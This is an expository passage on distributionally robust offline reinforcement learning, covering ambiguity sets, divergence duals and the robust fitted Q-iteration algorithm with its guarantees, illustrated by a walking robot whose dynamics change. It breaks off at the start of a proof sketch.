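# Distributionally robust offline reinforcement learning when the dynamics change

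## Learning from one system's records to control a system that behaves differently

Distributionally robust offline reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to control a system from old records alone, when the system being controlled may behave differently from the one recorded. The methods are distributionally robust because they consider a set of probability distributions over what happens next and choose the controller that does best under the least favourable of them. They combine offline reinforcement learning with robust dynamic programming, an older subject from operations research.

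Engineers might log a few hundred thousand steps from a walking robot with a certain body mass and joint friction, then want a controller for a second robot that carries a battery pack and has worn joints. They have no logs from the second robot, and letting it learn by trial and error would mean letting it fall. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) list mass and friction among the settings that can differ between a real mobile robot and its simulator, and warn that learned controllers can fail badly under even mild changes.

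### States, actions and long-run reward

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the robot, the angles and speeds of its body and joints), a set of actions (motor torques) and a reward for each action in each state (say, forward speed minus energy used). It also has dynamics, or a transition kernel P, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after the robot takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Mass and friction affect P. On a heavier robot, for example, the same torque in the same posture leads to a different distribution of next postures.

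A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the sum of the rewards it produces, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return, which is 100 in this example. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

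The value function V(s) gives a policy's expected return from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Anyone who has the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q in each state. That Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over b of Q(s′, b) ], with s′ drawn from P.

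Value iteration uses the equation as an update. It puts any initial guess for Q into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. The update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest gap between any two guesses by at most γ, so every starting guess converges to the same solution. After k rounds, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

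### Offline learning and fitted Q-iteration

Value iteration needs P, which the engineers do not have. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed dataset with no further interaction with the system. The dataset here is a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′). *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) motivates this setting with applications involving patients, students and customers, because people are hard to simulate and experiments can harm them, while logs of normal operation can supply the data.

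Many of the robust methods modify an algorithm called fitted Q-iteration, which Jiang and Xie credit to Ernst and colleagues in 2005. It starts from an arbitrary function f as its first guess at the Q-function and then repeats three steps:

1. For each logged transition, compute the target r + γ · max over b of f(s′, b).
2. By least squares, fit a new function that predicts the target from (s, a), choosing it from some fixed class such as linear functions or neural networks.
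3. Put the new function in place of f.

The final policy takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state. The function that minimises squared error is the conditional mean of the target, so least-squares regression averages over the next states in the log. This average approximates the expectation under P without requiring an explicit model of P.

Choosing the function class takes more care than in ordinary regression. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996, as Jiang and Xie recount, that the variant that evaluates one fixed policy can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a class that contains the right answer. Each round's target depends on the previous round's function, so the class has to contain the Bellman update of every function in it, a condition known as Bellman completeness. Adding functions to a class that meets this condition can break it, so using a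 bigger network is not a safe remedy.

Even if all of that goes well, the average in step 2 still runs over next states that the recorded robot reached. With a perfect function class and unlimited, varied logs, fitted Q-iteration therefore finds the best policy for the recorded robot. Panaganti and colleagues observe that earlier theory of offline learning assumed the policy would run on the same system that generated the data.

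### Too little data, or the wrong robot

Suppose the recorded robot, in some posture, falls after 5% of its brisk steps, and the engineers have to estimate that figure from its logs. Their estimation error is typically about two percentage points with 100 logged brisk steps and about 0.2 with 10,000. Now suppose the second robot, with its heavier body, falls after 25% of brisk steps in that posture. Ten million more steps from the first robot would nearly eliminate the estimation error in the 5% figure, but the engineers would know no more about the 25% than before, because the second robot has different dynamics.

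Scarce data and changed dynamics are easy to confuse because both create uncertainty about P. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) uses pessimism where samples are scarce and distributional robustness where the deployed environment differs from the one that produced the data. The engineers need both methods. Corrupted training data, where someone has tampered with the log, and disturbed observations, where the sensors give the policy a false state, are separate problems.

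### A step that nobody logged

Suppose the robot could also lunge from the same posture, but the log contains no lunges. The fitted function still returns a value for the lunge, as it does for any input, but there is no record to check it against. If the value is too high, the maximum in step 1 selects it. The inflated value then enters the targets of every state that leads to this posture, and spreads further back in later rounds. Under the finished policy, the robot walks into position and lunges. A robot that learned by trial and error would try the lunge, fall, and lower its estimate, but offline learning has no new trials to correct the error.

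Coverage, or concentrability, measures how well the data represent what a policy would do. It is the largest value, across all state-action pairs, of the policy's (discounted) visit frequency divided by the pair's frequency in the data. A value near 1 means that the data closely resemble the policy's own behaviour. For a policy that lunges, the value is infinite because the data contain no lunges. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this mismatch between the learned policy and the policy that collected the data as the key challenge of the field, and *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) notes that data often lack the coverage that analyses assume.

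Pessimism is the standard answer: subtract a penalty from any value estimate that few data support. In the version that Chi and colleagues present for small problems, the algorithm counts transitions to get an estimated P and then updates with

Q(s, a) = max{ r(s, a) + γ · (estimated mean of next value) − b(s, a), 0 }.

The penalty b falls as the number of logged visits to (s, a) rises. With no visits, it reaches its maximum, slightly above the effective horizon, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The lunge's reward is at most 1 and its discounted future value is at most 99, so the penalty exceeds their sum and the lunge's value is 0, whatever placeholder the algorithm uses for the missing transitions. A step with ample records has only a small penalty, so the algorithm chooses it over the lunge.

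The pessimistic policy will never try the lunge, even if it was the best move, but pessimism demands much less of the data. Jiang and Xie show why using a single choice among several actions. If the learner picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, its loss relative to any rival action is at most the gap between that rival's true mean and the rival's own lower bound. One good, well-logged action is therefore enough to keep the loss small, however thin the records of the others. Picking the action with the highest raw average doesn't guarantee this, because a poorly sampled action can have the highest average by luck. For full decision processes, the same logic replaces all-policy coverage (a bounded ratio for every candidate policy) with single-policy coverage (a bounded ratio for the one policy that the learner hopes to match).

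None of this helps with the second robot, which is heavier. The brisk step makes it fall, but the penalty on that step is small because the data contain 10,000 records of it.

### The worst case over a set of dynamics

For changed dynamics the methods turn to the robust Markov decision process. Its theory goes back to Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report whose journal version is Iyengar (2005), and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. A set of dynamics takes the place of the single P. A policy's worst-case return, or robust value, is the lowest expected return it gets under any dynamics in the set, and the goal is the policy that makes this as high as possible:

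max over policies π of [ min over P in the set of (expected return of π under P) ].

In the offline setting, the set is centred on the dynamics that produced the log, called the nominal dynamics. It contains all dynamics whose next-state distribution, at every state-action pair, lies within a distance ρ, the radius, of the nominal one. There are several ways to measure this distance. When ρ = 0, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again. Many papers call the set the uncertainty set, but "ambiguity set" is clearer. Iyengar uses "ambiguity", following a convention in decision analysis that keeps "uncertainty" for chance with known probabilities.

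In an invented example, being upright after a brisk step is worth 100, being upright after a cautious step is worth 90, and a fall is worth 0. On the recorded robot, the chance of a fall is 5% for the brisk step and 4% for the cautious one, so the brisk step has the higher expected value, 95 against 86.4. If the ambiguity set allows those chances to rise to 25% and 8%, the worst-case expected values are 75 and 82.8, and the robust policy chooses the cautious step. If the robot turns out not to have changed, that choice lowers the expected value by 8.6.

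Both founding papers addressed errors in estimating transition probabilities, not the differences between two robots. Nilim and El Ghaoui observed that optimal policies can be very sensitive to these probabilities, which people often estimate badly. Iyengar built ambiguity sets as confidence regions around the estimated probabilities, with a radius inversely proportional to the number of logged transitions from the state-action pair. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* likewise uses an observation history to construct a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. These sets shrink to a single point as the log grows, which is right for estimation error but wrong for the battery pack. There the radius has to stay as large as the difference between the two robots, and somebody has to choose it because logs from the first robot cannot show how large that difference is.

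Searching a set of complete dynamics for the worst member looks hopeless, and in general it is hard. Rectangularity makes it manageable. This is the assumption that the worst case may be chosen separately for each state-action pair. Iyengar explains it through an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics: the adversary's choice at one pair does not restrict any later choice. The large minimisation then splits into one small minimisation per pair, and the Bellman update becomes the robust Bellman operator T:

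(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in the set for (s, a) of E[ max over b of Q(s′, b) ], with s′ drawn from p.

Iyengar proved that this operator is still a contraction with factor γ. If applying the operator to two guesses gives different results at some state-action pair, we can evaluate both guesses under the distribution that is worst for the one with the lower result. The other guess's own minimum is no higher than its value under this distribution, so the results differ by at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. Value iteration therefore still converges to a single solution. There is also an optimal policy that never randomises, because mixing two actions gives a weighted average of their separate worst cases, which cannot exceed the better of the two.

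A rectangular set gives the adversary too much freedom. A heavier body is heavier in every posture, but a rectangular set may contain dynamics that make the robot heavy in mid-stride and light on landing. Iyengar conceded that the assumption is not always appropriate and is most troublesome over an infinite horizon, where the adversary may choose again each time the same state-action pair comes up. However, he showed that if a policy applies the same rule at every step, its worst-case value is the same whether the dynamics stay fixed or keep changing. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the conference version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the fixed-dynamics problem seemed hard to solve over a finite horizon, so they solved the time-varying problem as a conservative substitute. A robot's mass does stay fixed during a walk, however,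 and Iyengar noted that applying one unchanging rule is no longer optimal against fixed dynamics. A policy with memory could learn from its first few steps how heavy the robot is.

Both founding papers also assume that the planner can write down the ambiguity set, which the engineers cannot do. Panaganti and colleagues stress that an offline learner has only transitions from the nominal dynamics. The nominal dynamics themselves are unknown, so the set around them is unknown too. The robust Bellman operator also requires an expectation under dynamics that produced none of the learner's data.

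## Ambiguity sets and the worst-case value update

Rectangularity splits the robust Bellman operator into one small problem per state-action pair. Fix a pair, let p₀ be its next-state distribution under the nominal dynamics, and let V(s′) be the value of the best action in next state s′. The problem is to find

min over p with D(p, p₀) ≤ ρ of E_p[V(s′)],

where p is a candidate distribution, E_p is the expectation under it, and D is some measure of distance. The choice of D determines which changes the adversary may make, and how easily a learner can estimate the minimum from a log.

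Suppose a step leaves the robot upright with probability 0.9 and fallen with probability 0.1. Being upright is worth 10 and falling is worth 0, so the expected value is 9. If the adversary raises the chance of a fall to 0.2, the expected value drops to 8.

### Four distances

Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, work with four distances that recur throughout the literature. The simplest is total variation (TV):

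TV(p, p₀) = ½ · Σ |p(s′) − p₀(s′)|, summed over next states.

This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn p₀ into p, which is 0.1 in the example. An adversary with radius ρ may move up to ρ of probability from any next states to any others. It does the most damage by moving the full ρ from the best next states to the worst of all states.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on ratios of probabilities:

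KL(p, p₀) = Σ p(s′) · log( p(s′) / p₀(s′) ).

In the example it equals 0.2 · log 2 + 0.8 · log(8/9), or about 0.044 with natural logarithms. The adversary can reweight the next states that already occur, and large multiples are expensive. Chi-square distance has a similar effect, but the cost rises more steeply for rare outcomes:

χ²(p, p₀) = Σ (p(s′) − p₀(s′))² / p₀(s′).

The example gives 0.01/0.1 + 0.01/0.9, or about 0.111.

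Wasserstein distance also requires a distance d between states. In its basic form, it is the smallest possible total, over all ways of rearranging p₀ into p, of each amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. If the fallen state lies 5 units from the upright one, the change in the example gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The adversary can move many next states slightly or a few of them a long way. The other three distances do not use d, so moving probability to a nearly identical posture counts the same as moving it to one across the room.

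The same radius therefore allows different amounts of change under different distances. Xu and colleagues tested this on a gambling game in which a player bets on coin flips. If heads is more likely than tails, the best ordinary policy bets one dollar at a time, but a robust policy departs from it if its ambiguity set contains a coin that favours tails. With a nominal 0.6 chance of heads and a radius of 0.2, the robust policies for all four distances departed from it. With a nominal chance of 0.7 and the same radius, the robust policies differed from one another. This is because the lowest chance of heads in the set depends on the distance, and is calculated here as 0.5 under total variation, about 0.495 under chi-square and about 0.39 under KL.

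### Rare and impossible outcomes

Suppose falls were rarer on the recorded robot, and the adversary again adds 0.1 to their probability. The expected value drops by 1 in every row of this table, but the radius the ambiguity set needs to include the change varies enormously.

| Nominal chance of a fall | TV | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.169 | 1.01 |
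| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | infinite | infinite |

In the last row, the recorded robot never falls from this posture. A total-variation adversary can still add a fall, but a KL or chi-square adversary cannot at any radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains the difference by writing all three distances as φ-divergences, Σ p₀(s′) · φ( p(s′)/p₀(s′) ), where φ is convex. If p₀(s′) is 0, the ratio is infinite, and whether the divergence is finite depends on how fast φ grows. Total variation uses φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, which grows linearly, so the divergence stays finite. It is infinite for KL and chi-square because their φ grows faster than linearly.

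The 2019 review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses "popping" for giving positive probability to an outcome that had none, and "suppressing" for reducing an outcome's positive probability to zero. A total-variation adversary can do both. Under KL as defined above, the adversary can suppress outcomes but not pop them. Swapping the two arguments of KL reverses this.

The battery pack's extra weight may tip the robot over in a posture from which the lighter robot never fell, and a KL set excludes that possibility however large its radius. A total-variation set includes it, but also allows changes that no battery could cause. With probability ρ, the adversary can send a robot that is standing still to the worst state in the entire state space within one control step. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability moves, so such jumps use up more of the radius than small changes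 do. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, plotted worst-case distributions of uncertain demand and judged the Wasserstein ones more realistic than those from Burg entropy, which is KL with its arguments swapped. Their comparison doesn't involve a robot, but the weakness it exposes comes from ignoring the distance between outcomes, which also matters for postures.

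Gaps in the log cause a related problem. If the true chance of a fall is 0.1, a log with 20 records of the step has about a 12% chance of containing no falls. A KL set around the logged frequencies then contains only one distribution, in which the robot always stays upright, so the worst-case value is 10 at every radius. A total-variation set of radius 0.1 around the same frequencies gives 9, provided the learner's state space includes the fallen state.

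The worst-case value also stops changing at very large radii. Putting all the probability on the fall gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, so the worst-case value is 0 at that radius and any larger one. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian et al., 2026) proves that, in general, the robust problem becomes a "worst-path" problem once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal dynamics. The adversary then picks the worst next state that can occur under the nominal dynamics, however unlikely it is.

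### The total-variation dual

Searching over all distributions p looks like a large optimisation. Duality replaces it with a search over a single number, the dual variable. For total variation, that number is a cap η on the next state's value:

min over p of E_p[V] = max over η of { η − E_{p₀}[(η − V(s′))₊] − ρ · (η − V_min)₊ }.

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and V_min is the lowest value of any state. Panaganti and colleagues derive the formula from a general theorem about φ-divergences, but there is also a direct argument.

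Replace every value above η by η. The capped value is min(V, η), which equals η − (η − V)₊. Capping never raises a value, so E_p[V] is at least E_p[min(V, η)] for every p. If η is at least V_min, the capped value lies between V_min and η, so moving ρ of probability can lower its expectation by at most ρ · (η − V_min). It follows that, for every p in the set,

E_p[V] ≥ E_{p₀}[min(V, η)] − ρ · (η − V_min),

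and the right-hand side is the expression in the braces. If η is below V_min, that expression is just η, which is also a valid lower bound. No choice of η can therefore exceed the true minimum.

Some η attains the bound. It is a value for which the top ρ of the nominal probability, ranked by next-state value, lies at or above η and the rest lies at or below it. If the adversary moves that top ρ to the worst state, no probability remains on values above η, so capping values at η does not change the expectation. Each unit of moved probability lowers the capped expectation by exactly η − V_min, so both inequalities hold with equality.

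In the example, ρ is 0.1 and V_min is 0. For η between 0 and 10, the expression is η − 0.1η − 0.1η = 0.8η. Above 10, it is 9 − 0.1η, which falls as η grows. The maximum is 8, at η = 10, as it should be.

The formula still contains V_min, the minimum value over the whole state space. A program can look up V_min in a table of states, but it would have to search for it when a neural network estimates values over continuous postures. Robust fitted Q-iteration avoids the search by assuming a fail state whose value is known to be zero.

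### The KL dual

For KL the dual variable is a positive number λ, which acts as a price per unit of divergence:

min over p of E_p[V] = max over λ of { −λ · log E_{p₀}[exp(−V(s′)/λ)] − λρ }.

To derive it, write Z for the expectation inside the logarithm and define a tilted distribution

p_λ(s′) = p₀(s′) · exp(−V(s′)/λ) / Z.

It gives extra weight to next states with low values, and the tilt is stronger when λ is small. KL divergence is never negative, so KL(p, p_λ) ≥ 0 for every p. Substituting the definition of p_λ gives

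KL(p, p_λ) = KL(p, p₀) + E_p[V]/λ + log Z ≥ 0.

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives E_p[V] ≥ −λ · log Z − λ · KL(p, p₀). Every p in the set has KL(p, p₀) ≤ ρ, so E_p[V] is at least −λ · log Z − λρ. Equality holds if p is the tilted distribution and λ makes its divergence from p₀ exactly ρ. The worst case under KL therefore reweights the nominal next states exponentially. If the radius is too large for any λ to match, the maximum lies at the limit λ = 0, which gives the lowest value among the possible next states. This is the collapse at radius 2.3 in the example.

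We can check the formula at radius 0.0444 with λ = 12.33. Then exp(−10/λ) is 0.444, and Z = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.5. The first term is −12.33 × log 0.5, or 8.55, and subtracting 12.33 × 0.0444, or 0.55, leaves 8. The tilted distribution gives the fall a probability of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which matches the adversary's choice in the example.

The worst-case value is simpler to compute for a chi-square set when the radius ρ is small enough that no probability would have to go below zero. It equals the nominal mean of V minus the square root of the product of ρ and the nominal variance of V. In the example, the mean and variance are both 9 and ρ is 1/9, so the worst-case value is 9 − 1 = 8.

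### Why one robot's log is enough to compute the worst case

Importance sampling can estimate expectations under other dynamics p from data logged under the nominal dynamics p₀, by weighting each transition by p(s′)/p₀(s′). Panaganti and colleagues avoid it because the estimates often have high variance and a learner would need new weights for every candidate p.

The dual formulas take expectations only under p₀, the distribution that produced the log, so the engineers can compute the worst-case value without data from a heavier robot. Suppose the log contains ten records of the step, nine upright and one fallen. At η = 10, (η − V)₊ is 0 for the nine upright records and 10 for the fallen one, so its average is 1. The total-variation dual then gives a worst-case value of 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

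The engineers still have to choose a distance measure and a radius, and assume that the second robot's dynamics lie inside the set. If the real chance of a fall is 0.4, the worst-case value for a radius of 0.1 is still 8, but the robot's expected value is 6.

### One logged next state per pair

A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it almost never repeats exactly the same action in exactly the same state. Each state-action pair in the log therefore typically has only one recorded next state. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration handles this well because its regression averages the targets of many similar pairs.

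The total-variation dual keeps this property. For a fixed η, the expression in the braces is linear in p₀, so it is an average over next states of a quantity that depends on only one next state. In the example, with η = 10, an upright record gives 10 − 0 − 1 = 9 and a fall gives 10 − 10 − 1 = −1. The mean is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8, which is the correct value.

The cap η has to stay fixed while the learner averages over records. If the learner chose the best η for each record separately, it would get 9 from an upright record and 0 from a fall, which average to 8.1. Xu and colleagues point out that, for all four distances, the worst-case value computed from an estimated distribution does not average to the true one. For total variation, robust fitted Q-iteration avoids this problem by fitting η as a function of state and action over the whole dataset.

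With KL the trouble goes deeper, because the logarithm sits outside the expectation. Replace the expectation by a single logged next state and the logarithm cancels the exponential:

−λ · log exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λρ = V(s′) − λρ.

At the correct λ of 12.33, this averages to 9 − 0.55 = 8.45 instead of 8. More data of the same kind, with one next state per pair, would not remove the error. The error is always optimistic, because the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average. A learner that also tunes λ on these single-record estimates does worse. V(s′) − λρ is largest at λ = 0, where the estimate is V(s′), so the average is 9 and the robust update reduces to the ordinary one.

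Researchers call this the double-sampling problem. The name comes from methods that need the square of an expectation, which can be estimated without bias by multiplying estimates from two independent next states. Two are not enough for a logarithm, because averaging the exponentials over two independent next states in the example still gives about 8.27. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *DR-SAC* that a learner would have to group the records by exact state-action pair, and in continuous spaces nearly all the groups would be empty. They instead train a generative model on the logged data and draw many artificial next states for each pair. The estimate then depends on the model's accuracy, including in the rare bad outcomes to which the exponential gives the most weight.

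Cui and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the non-linear structure of the KL dual. That is right for the formula above, but one can write the same quantity differently. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, use a dual with an extra variable η, which for KL takes the form

−λ · log E_{p₀}[exp(−V/λ)] = max over η of { η − λ · E_{p₀}[exp((η − V(s′))/λ − 1)] }.

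For fixed η and λ, the right-hand side is linear in p₀, so one next state per pair gives an unbiased estimate. In the example, the best η is about 20.9. An upright record then gives 9.92 and a fall gives −3.78. Their weighted mean is 8.55, the same as the first term of the KL dual. The estimate is noisy, however, because the exponential can become very large when λ is small compared with the range of values.

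They apply this to a penalised problem that has no radius. The adversary may choose any p that adds no new outcomes, and it minimises the expected value plus λ · D(p, p₀), where the designer sets λ in advance. The size of the change the adversary makes therefore depends on the values at each state-action pair. At λ = 12.33, the adversary raises the chance of a fall from 0.1 to 0.2 if being upright is worth 10, but only to about 0.108 if it is worth 1. A ball of fixed radius allows the same change in both cases. The extra variable would also work for the ball, because the general theorem that Panaganti and colleagues use for total variation has two dual variables and takes its only expectation over nominal data. The learner would then have to fit both η and λ as functions of state and action.

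### The Wasserstein dual

For the basic Wasserstein distance, the dual is

min over p of E_p[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_{p₀}[ min over s″ of ( V(s″) + λ · d(s″, s′) ) ] − λρ }.

For each nominal next state s′, the adversary can substitute a lower-value state s″, with a penalty of λ per unit of distance. With the two states 5 units apart and ρ = 0.5, the upright state contributes the smaller of 10 and 5λ, and the fallen state contributes 0. The expression equals 4λ up to λ = 2 and falls after that, so its maximum is 8.

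For fixed λ this is again an average over nominal next states, and one record per state-action pair is enough. The hard part is now the inner minimum, which requires searching, for every record, over the values of states that nobody logged. This is easy in a small table. If V is a neural network, the search tends to find states whose value the network underestimates, since few data constrain it there.

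The result also depends on how smooth V is. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst case can't be more than Lρ below the nominal mean. With L = 2 and ρ = 0.5, that bound is 1, which matches the drop in the example. But a walking robot's value function can drop sharply where a slight extra lean separates a recoverable posture from a fall. If the upright state were only 0.01 units from a state worth 0, a radius of 0.009 would be enough to lower the expected value from 9 to 0.

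## Robust fitted Q-iteration

The total-variation dual works with one logged next state per state-action pair, as long as the cap η does not depend on which next state occurred. In 2022, Panaganti and colleagues used this property to build an offline algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI). It keeps the loop of ordinary fitted Q-iteration and adds a second regression to each round to learn the cap as a function g(s, a).

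### One round of the algorithm

The inputs are a log of N transitions, the discount factor γ, the radius ρ and two function classes. Class F contains candidate Q-functions, with values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Class G contains candidate caps, with values between 0 and 2/(ρ(1 − γ)). The first guess is Q₀ = 0. If V_k(s′) stands for the highest value of Q_k(s′, b) over actions b, round k has three steps:

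1. From G, choose the function g_k that minimises the average over the log of (g(s, a) − V_k(s′))₊ − (1 − ρ) · g(s, a).
2. For each transition, compute the target y = r + γ · [ (1 − ρ) · g_k(s, a) − (g_k(s, a) − V_k(s′))₊ ].
3. From F, choose by least squares the function Q_{k+1} that best predicts y from (s, a).

After K rounds, the policy takes the action with the highest Q_K in each state.

The loss in step 1 is the total-variation dual with its sign reversed and V_min set to 0. Minimising it at a single pair would give the best η for that pair, but a log of a million transitions would need about a million such searches. Panaganti and colleagues replace these with one search over functions g, using a theorem from variational analysis that lets them swap a minimum and an average. The loss at a pair depends on g only through its value at that pair, so a function that can take any value at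 each pair can minimise the loss at all of them simultaneously. A function from a limited class has to trade off the loss at some pairs against the loss at others, which is also how it combines their data.

Step 1 is quantile regression. Apart from a term that does not involve g, the loss is the standard one for estimating a quantile, and its minimiser is the (1 − ρ)-quantile of the next state's value. At ρ = 0.3, g(s, a) estimates the 70th percentile, and the adversary takes probability from the outcomes above it.

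Here is one target worked out by hand. The log contains ten records of the same brisk step, each with reward 1, and ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99. According to V_k, the next state was worth 10 in two records, 8 in five, 4 in two and 0 in one, where the robot fell. The 70th percentile is 8. At g = 8, the average loss is 1.6 − 5.6 = −4.0, compared with −3.8 at g = 10 and −2.4 at g = 4, so step 1 chooses 8. For the fall, step 2 then gives

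y = 1 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 8 − 8) = −1.38.

| Next state's value | Records | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10.90 | 6.54 |
| 8 | 5 | 8.92 | 6.54 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.96 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.38 |
| Average | | 7.73 | 4.96 |

The robust average is 1 + 0.99 × 4, and 4 is the correct worst-case value. An adversary that can move 0.3 of the probability turns both 10s and one of the 8s into falls, which leaves 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 4. The individual targets mean little until the regression in step 3 averages them into a worst-case value, and a target can even be −1.38, which is not a possible return.

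An overly flexible class G spoils this. If g can match each record separately, the loss is smallest when g(s, a) equals that record's own V_k(s′), and every target becomes r + γ(1 − ρ) · V_k(s′). The average in the example is then 5.71 instead of 4.96, and RFQI has turned into ordinary fitted Q-iteration with a smaller discount factor. (The exact robust update has this same form when every action has only one possible next state, as in a deterministic simulator.)

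### The fail state

The general dual contains the term ρ · (η − V_min)₊, where V_min is the lowest value of any state. Panaganti and colleagues remove V_min by assuming a fail state, which has zero reward and which no action can leave under any dynamics in the ambiguity set. Their example is a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. The fail state has value 0, and rewards are never negative, so V_min is 0 and the term becomes ρη. Subtracting it from η gives the (1 − ρ)η in steps 1 and 2.

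*Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the fail state to be absorbing only under the nominal dynamics. This is enough because an adversary gains nothing by letting a robot leave a state whose value is 0.

The fail-state assumption removes the need for a search, and it also addresses a gap in the data. A total-variation adversary can send the robot to a state that the nominal dynamics never reach, and no log from those dynamics, however long, contains information about what happens there. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves a corresponding result for learning by interaction, which is intractable with a total-variation set and no further assumption. The paper makes the problem tractable by assuming that the lowest value is zero, a condition that generalises the fail state. The difficulty with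 unreached states does not arise with a KL or chi-square set, so *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) assumes failure states only for total variation.

A designer can also add an artificial fail state that no other state leads to under the nominal dynamics. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) points out that this leaves the optimal value and policy under those dynamics unchanged. But it can greatly change the worst case. If every real state is worth at least 50, the adversary can now send its share of the probability to a much worse state.

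The fail state also caps robust values. At every step the adversary can end the run with probability ρ, so no worst-case value exceeds 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) when rewards are at most 1. For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, this bound is about 2, whereas an ordinary value can reach 100.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The theorem treats the logged state-action pairs as independent draws from a fixed distribution μ, and it rests on four assumptions.

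1. Coverage: for every policy, the discounted frequency with which it visits a pair under the nominal dynamics is at most √C times the pair's frequency under μ. The largest ratio is therefore √C, and C is its square.
2. Approximate completeness: for every f in F, some function in F approximates the robust Bellman update Tf with a mean squared error of at most ε_c over μ.
3. The fail state.
4. Approximate dual realisability: for every f in F, the best cap function in G has an expected dual loss within ε_dual of the lowest that any function could achieve.

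Let J(π) be the worst-case return of policy π averaged over starting states, π* the best robust policy and π_K the policy after K rounds. For finite classes of sizes |F| and |G|, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

J(π*) − J(π_K) ≤ γᴷ/(1 − γ)² + √C · (√(6ε_c) + γ · ε_dual)/(1 − γ)² + [16/(ρ(1 − γ)³)] · √( 18 · C · log(2|F||G|/δ) / N ).

The first term is the error from stopping after K rounds, and it shrinks geometrically as K grows. The second is the error from function classes that cannot represent the right answers, and neither more rounds nor more data would reduce it. Only the third term depends on the amount of data. It falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many transitions. It also depends on the logarithm of the function classes' size, or of a covering number if the classes are infinite.

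The third term has three factors of 1/(1 − γ). One comes from the range of the regression targets, since values can be as large as the effective horizon. Another comes from adding up the fitting errors of successive rounds, each discounted by γ relative to the next. The last comes from the final policy, which can lose a little value at every step. The first two terms of the bound each have only two factors. The first term comes only from the error of the initial guess, so it involves no sum over rounds, and the second does not depend on the range of the targets.

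The 1/ρ comes from the upper limit of G, 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), and a better choice of G would avoid it. The best cap is a quantile of next-state values, so it never needs to exceed the largest possible value. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* proves the dual with this smaller search range. If G has the same upper limit, the targets stay within about one effective horizon and the 1/ρ factor disappears. The printed bound diverges as ρ approaches 0, even though the robust problem reduces to the ordinary one at ρ = 0.

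Panaganti and colleagues also restate the theorem as a sample size. Leaving out C and the approximation errors, they need N of order log(|F||G|/δ)/((ρε)²(1 − γ)⁴) for a loss of ε/(1 − γ). A loss of ε requires (1 − γ)⁶ in the denominator. The comparison table in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* lists the fourth power beside other algorithms' sample sizes for a loss of ε, which makes RFQI's guarantee look stronger than it is. Panaganti and colleagues' own comparison with ordinary fitted Q-iteration uses the same loss scale for both algorithms. In that comparison, robustness adds a factor of 1/ρ² and the log|G| term.

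### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the greedy policy's total loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average error in Q_K. The policy would be optimal if Q_K were exact, but errors in Q_K can make it choose badly at every step.

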